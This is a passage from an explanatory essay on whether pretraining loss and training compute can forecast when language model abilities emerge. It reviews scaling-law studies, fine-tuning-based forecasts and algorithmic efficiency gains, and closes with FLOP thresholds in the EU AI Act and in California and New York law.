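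The table shows results on two such tasks for text generated by an artificial grammar. The two trained models each have 235 million parameters. In the second case, the researchers added a training objective designed to worsen performance on the tasks without raising the loss. The look-up table is an imaginary model that stores the true probability of every missing word.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
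|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table gives the right probabilities, so it has the best possible loss. But its scores are the worst, because the classifier can't easily recover the grammar from those probabilities.

At the same loss, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones, depending on the kind of artificial text. Models also kept improving on the tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

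To explain this, Liu and colleagues note that many parameter settings give the same loss. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness in training pushes a model towards "flat" settings, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the tasks. A large network can reproduce any smaller one and has many other possible settings, so its flattest setting can be flatter than the smaller network's.

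Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from their lowest possible loss, and that these experiments tested models by training them, or a classifier, on the new task rather than by prompting. Both points are fair. Prompting matters because a prompted model's answers come directly from its predictions, so two models that made the same predictions on every prompt would have the same prompted abilities, even if their internal activity differed.

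Models with the same average loss can still make different predictions on some prompts. Liu and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity.

Exceptions also occur on ordinary text. Saunshi and colleagues' model with similar groups of layers improved at mathematics with almost no change in loss. Studies of mixture-of-experts models also found differences in knowledge or reasoning at equal training loss, though they disagreed about which of the two differed. Du and colleagues list these models among the designs they had not tested. Their shared curves are good evidence about ordinary transformers of similar design, but not about every way of using the same compute.

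The title finding of *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* is a weaker objection. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped.

But the loss hypothesis requires only that models with the same loss have the same score. The trend can be uneven, as it was on MMLU, where scores stayed at chance and then climbed. Lourie and colleagues themselves accept that models with equal loss tend to perform equally. Tests that show no trend are a bigger problem for the hypothesis, since loss explains nothing about those scores. In at least one case, though, the trend was missing because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

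### Cause, intermediate step or gauge

Training lowers a model's loss only by changing its parameters, which also determine its answers to test questions. Similarly, among pupils who follow the same curriculum, the average mark may be a good guide to who can do calculus, but a pupil can raise their average by improving in history without learning any calculus.

The average loss also barely changes when a model learns many of these abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the training text is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.0003 nats, which is too small to see on a plot. So when an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 nats, the drop to 2.2 probably didn't produce it. A better explanation is that models trained on the same text learn skills in a similar order, and the loss indicates how far through that order a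 model is.

The loss on the right answers is closer to a real intermediate step between compute and ability. Du and colleagues note that a model's probability of giving a particular answer follows directly from its loss on that answer, which can differ a lot from its average loss. But the loss on the right answers is almost the same thing as the ability, so it explains little about where the ability came from.

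Present evidence suggests that average loss is best treated as an indicator of a model's abilities, and usually a better one than compute. Unlike a FLOP count, it reflects how well compute was split between parameters and data, and how well the learning rate and other settings were chosen. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Their own method uses loss as an indicator, since it assumes that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity.

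A direct test of that assumption would compare models that reach the same loss on the same text in very different ways. Researchers could train a small model on a lot of text, a large model on little text, a mixture-of-experts model and a looped model. They would train each setup with several seeds and stop at losses just above and just below a suspected threshold. If scores varied no more between setups than between seeds, parameters, tokens and design would affect the ability only through the loss.

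Even that result wouldn't show that lowering the loss helps produce the ability rather than only indicating progress towards it. To test that, researchers would have to change the loss without changing the relevant training text. They could train one model on mathematics and novels, and another on the same mathematics and legal documents, then measure both models' loss on a fixed mixture of mathematics and novels. The second model would have a higher loss at each stage of training. If both models still learned to do sums after the same amount of mathematics, the average loss would be only an indicator. If the second model learned only once its loss had fallen to the level at which the first had learned, that would be evidence that better prediction in general is a step towards the ability.

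## Can training compute forecast when an ability will appear?

If training compute could forecast a model's abilities, developers and governments would know what to prepare for before the model was trained. Some philosophers object that the theory behind such forecasts is too vague to test.

### The testability objection

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) splits the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a model's loss on text kept out of training falls as a power law of compute. Researchers can test this by checking whether the curve flattens at some compute budget. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think no experiment could refute the strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model gains no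 new abilities, supporters can wait for a still larger one.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that we know how to measure a model's abilities. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some reason to think that the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody has shown the same for language models, so a model's IQ score means very little.

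Untestability is a good objection to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, which predicts more sophisticated behaviour without specifying what it will be. The objection doesn't apply to the threshold claim, which ties a named ability to a number of FLOPs and is testable, since experiments with induction heads and practice questions have already produced evidence against it.

Part of the objection also rests on a definition. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat unpredictability as part of what makes an ability emergent, so an ability that someone forecast correctly would no longer count as emergent. But if someone correctly forecasts when models will start to solve word problems, it hardly matters whether we call the ability emergent. The forecaster has to name the ability and the point at which it will appear before seeing the result. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also want researchers to register their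 predictions in advance.

### Fine-tuning small models to see ahead

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because a row of chance scores gives no hint of when they will rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get round this by fine-tuning the models on the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, so weaker models can already do it. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability emerges in weaker models still. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift, measured in FLOPs, when they gave older models practice questions.)

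For a given amount of fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues describe accuracy like this:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the loss at which the ability emerges. While L is above E, accuracy stays at its floor, B. Below E, it rises in a straight line with slope A. The researchers then assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

E = k × (log n)^α + c

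They fit the two formulas jointly to the results of many fine-tuning runs. Then they set n to the number of solved examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt and use the resulting value of E as their forecast. As an invented example, suppose the ability emerges at a loss of 2.1 nats with 10,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.0 with 1,000. If α is 1, each tenfold cut in examples lowers E by 0.1, so the ability should emerge at 1.8 with the 10 examples in a prompt.

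The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model, nearly all of which scored at chance, and used the larger models to find the true point of emergence. The forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

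To see how far ahead the method works, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and repeated the forecast. They compared the compute of the best remaining checkpoint with that of the earliest checkpoint to beat chance. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in FLOPs on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs were enough to forecast an ability that first appeared at about 5 × 10²².

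Researchers can forecast the emergence of a named ability from models that don't have it yet, which answers the testability objection. But these forecasts don't extend far beyond the compute of the models they are based on. The largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much compute as the next size down, so a forecast from the smaller model that worked only up to four times its compute would not have reached the largest.

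The 0.1-nat tolerance is also wide. According to the published Chinchilla formula, cutting the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 nats takes about four times as much compute, even with the best split between parameters and data. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its compute estimate was off by as large a factor as the forecast looked ahead. Many of the forecasts were much closer than that, but on GSM8K one failed even though forecasts from both earlier and later checkpoints succeeded.

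Snell and colleagues' method forecasts the loss at which an ability will appear, and converting that loss into FLOPs requires a scaling law for the same training text. Forecasting loss instead of FLOPs can be an advantage. The second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text from the first, began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss (measured on the same outside text for both). Snell and colleagues predicted this order using only the 3-billion-parameter models. A forecast from FLOPs alone couldn't have distinguished the two versions.

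The researchers also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems. Each of the three Llama 2 models they used solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. After fine-tuning these models, they forecast that the ability would emerge in a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, likely between 250 and 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

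### Forecasting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the scores of existing models instead of training new ones. They collected results on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone nearly 80%.

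Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on the others. This partly answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's worry about measurement, although it doesn't show what the common factor is.

Ruan and colleagues treat the three combinations, S, as a model's general capabilities and link them to compute and to new tasks:

S = θ × log C + ν

accuracy on a new task = an S-shaped function of S

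The values of θ and ν differ between families because some turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. The second formula is the same for every family, so two models with equal general capabilities should do equally well on the new task, even if one used far more compute.

They tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks that the 2022 survey had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and predicted the scores of models that had used more. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the limit to a quarter of that, because too many models under the original limit could already do them. The forecasts from general capabilities were accurate, but those from FLOPs were much worse, probably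 because FLOPs aren't comparable between model families.

The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. By September it had checked them against 20 such models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts for the four tasks held up well. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin wanted this kind of advance prediction.

However, this is an easier problem than the one Snell and colleagues tackled, because some of the models used for fitting already scored slightly above chance. Applying the curve to a new model also requires its benchmark scores, which don't exist until someone has trained it. Within a single family, the main capability score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore estimate a planned model's scores from its compute budget and use them in the forecast, but only if the training text and methods stayed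 much the same.

A forecaster can also monitor a run in progress. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when a particular ability will appear in a run from an internal change known to come before it. Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 10 of 10 runs on one set-up and 9 of 10 on the other.

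The rule failed in an artificial language where the internal change was useful on its own. It wrongly predicted the ability in all ten runs that could never gain it, so Howe had to add a second condition. The models were small, and the method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know. However, the method accounts for variation between seeds, which a forecast from compute can't do because it gives the same result for any two runs with the same budget.

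### From FLOPs straight to accuracy

Once models have begun to do a task, compute forecasts their progress quite well, at least when the developer keeps the training recipe fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they used this formula:

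−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. A model that gets 40% on a test with four options has a Q of 0.2. If α is 0.2 (an invented value), ten times the compute raises the model's accuracy to about 52%, and a hundred times raises it to about 65%.

The researchers fitted A and α for each benchmark to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

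They also tried the more common approach of forecasting loss first and then converting it into accuracy. Its errors were about three times as large, which they blame on errors in the first step carrying over into the second. The two-step approach can still work. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses compute to predict the loss on correct answers, then uses that loss to predict accuracy, separately for each of 17 tasks. At 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, it predicts a combined score of 38.4%, and the actual score was 38.7%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out in a combined score.

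Two formulas based on training compute can forecast how fast an ability will improve after it emerges, but not when it will first appear. To fit the first, Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the second, which has the same restriction.

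That restriction also explains why some published forecasts cover a much larger increase in compute than Snell and colleagues' fourfold one. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly held out the models in a series that were trained with the most compute and tried to predict their results from those trained with less. On the benchmark it studied, the forecasts were useful when the models used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

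The training text has to stay the same as well. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, the formula still fitted eight general tests, but the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Details of the test can also matter. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trend differed between the studies on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly as loss fell in the other, which used more answer choices.

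### Why a FLOP threshold ages

Suppose an engineer finds a training method that gets the same performance from half the compute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOPs can now do what used to take 2 × 10²⁴. The larger figure is its effective compute:

effective compute = A × training compute

A is the efficiency of the training method relative to some reference method. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers usually infer it from the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Ruan and colleagues do something similar when they express a model's capabilities as the number of FLOPs a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

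If methods keep improving, a forecast that an ability will appear at a certain number of FLOPs goes out of date. The table shows how much compute it would take to match what once took 10²⁵ FLOPs, at three rates of improvement.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
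| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If the training compute needed for the ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a run only slightly bigger than GPT-3's would be enough after three years. If it fell by a factor of 6 each year, a run with about a seventh of GPT-3's compute would be enough by then.

The rate at which language models become more efficient is uncertain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They also cite an argument by Whitfill that the total is roughly ten times too high, because newer methods and bigger budgets tend to arrive together. That would lower the rate to about 2 times a year. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues made a new estimate from a wide range of benchmark scores in *A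 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found faster gains than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it.

The compute needed to reach a given score falls much faster for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, after any further training. The researchers fitted this limit to older models and checked how many newer ones exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of what was expected, but on hard mathematics problems the limit kept rising.

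This is encouraging for forecasts from compute, but the test was mild. It covered successive periods of only a few months and didn't extrapolate to larger budgets. A flat limit that ignored compute also did fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the forecast from compute.

Between the same study's earliest and latest data, the limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this progress must come from longer training, since the comparison fixes the number of parameters but not compute. Still, a size threshold for hard mathematics based on the early models would have been badly wrong.

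### When efficiency itself depends on scale

The table above assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small models with older and newer methods, comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the budget.

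Most other changes they tested, such as newer optimisers, saved little compute, and the proportion saved was about the same at every scale. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs, made small models 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352 times, and switching from Kaplan and colleagues' way of splitting compute to Hoffmann and colleagues' contributed another 3.7 times. Together these multiply to about 1,300 times, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The transformers in the experiment had at most 29 million parameters, so these totals depend on trends continuing over a huge untested range.

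If they are right, efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new discovery. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as compute budgets grow, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference method records steady progress, while one who uses the transformer records none. So A depends on the reference method and the budget as well as the date.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

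capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, in arbitrary units, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until the developer has more compute. The same work also suggests that the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. While compute budgets were growing, researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked well with large budgets, and they might have found different improvements if budgets had stayed the same.

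How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated depends on the size of the compute budget. A large laboratory may soon match last year's best model with a third of the compute, but someone with a ten-thousandth of the budget may not see the same rate of improvement. The hard mathematics results partly fit this pattern, because the upper limit on performance rose mainly at high compute between the older and newer models and showed little systematic change at low compute.

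### The compute that pretraining leaves out

So far, training compute has mostly meant pretraining compute. Developers now also use large amounts of compute after pretraining, which affects what the finished model can do.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing each token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the compute in this example, but all of it goes into problems that resemble the tests, so there is no reason to expect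 it to produce the same abilities as another 9% of pretraining.

In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's FLOPs don't include the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model may gain an ability with what looks like very little compute. Snell and colleagues list distillation among the training methods for which their forecasts might fail.

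Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-token answer uses roughly 10,000 times as much compute on the question as one that answers immediately. A model can also try several times. If each attempt at a programming problem has an independent 5% chance of success, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 attempts works.

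Real attempts at a problem aren't independent, so Krajewski and colleagues measured how extra attempts affect success. They extended their formula to predict the share of problems solved in k attempts from k and training compute. Its average error on larger models or more attempts was under 3 points. They found that extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. Under that formula, an ability has no single training threshold, because a model with less training can reach the same success rate with enough attempts.

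GPT-5 is probably the clearest example of the problem. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it was cheaper to improve performance by giving a smaller model more training after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, so this is an informed guess.

Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using compute data. GPT-4.5 has an estimated capability of 2.09, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress. By the researchers' rough conversion, GPT-5 can handle tasks that take a person about eight times as long as those GPT-4.5 can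 handle.

If Epoch AI is right, ranking these two models by total training compute gives the wrong order for their scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because GPT-5 at its high setting also uses a lot of compute when answering, and the scores don't show how much of its lead comes from that.

Such cases are getting harder to check. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training-compute estimates for 19 of the 27 closed systems it sampled, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems in the whole audit had both a training-compute estimate and a measurement of the length of task they can complete. A curve fitted to seven points is a weak basis for predicting the next model's abilities, especially when the newest models are missing.

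### FLOP thresholds in law

Lawmakers have nevertheless built training compute into regulation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing serious risks. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can apply it to models below the threshold on other grounds.

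California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so compute alone doesn't determine who must meet them.

A FLOP threshold is a sensible filter. Developers can calculate a run's FLOPs before training begins, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is also fairly hard to hide, because it needs a great many expensive chips for weeks or months. The budget claim also gives some reason to think that new abilities will usually appear first in the largest runs. If crossing the threshold leads mainly to reporting and closer testing, including a few harmless models does little harm to society. Most small companies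 and university groups will never come near the threshold.

Training compute is a poor measure of ability. The EU presumption links 10²⁵ FLOPs to capabilities, but two models trained with that much compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained two years from now with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs will match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models while remaining far below California's threshold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that very small developers may not catch up so quickly, but developers training models with about 10²⁵ FLOPs still could if efficiency gains at that scale are large.

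A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold as the ability comes to need less compute, but the rule would then cover more and more models, many of them weak ones whose developers had used the compute badly. Raising the threshold to cover only the largest training runs would keep the number of regulated companies small, but would exempt models with abilities that had worried lawmakers a few years earlier. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to watch the frontier, where unfamiliar abilities are most likely, or to control a particular dangerous ability wherever it appears. A compute threshold is much better suited to the first aim. For the second, a regulator has to test models for the ability itself, including models well below the threshold.

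The laws partly allow for these problems. The EU lets the Commission change the threshold as methods improve, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions starting in 2027. Besides pretraining compute, the EU Act's explanatory text counts compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, while California's definition counts compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer users.

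Distillation is harder to deal with because the expensive training run belongs to a different model, and sometimes to a different company. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which might be a small fraction of the original model's cost.
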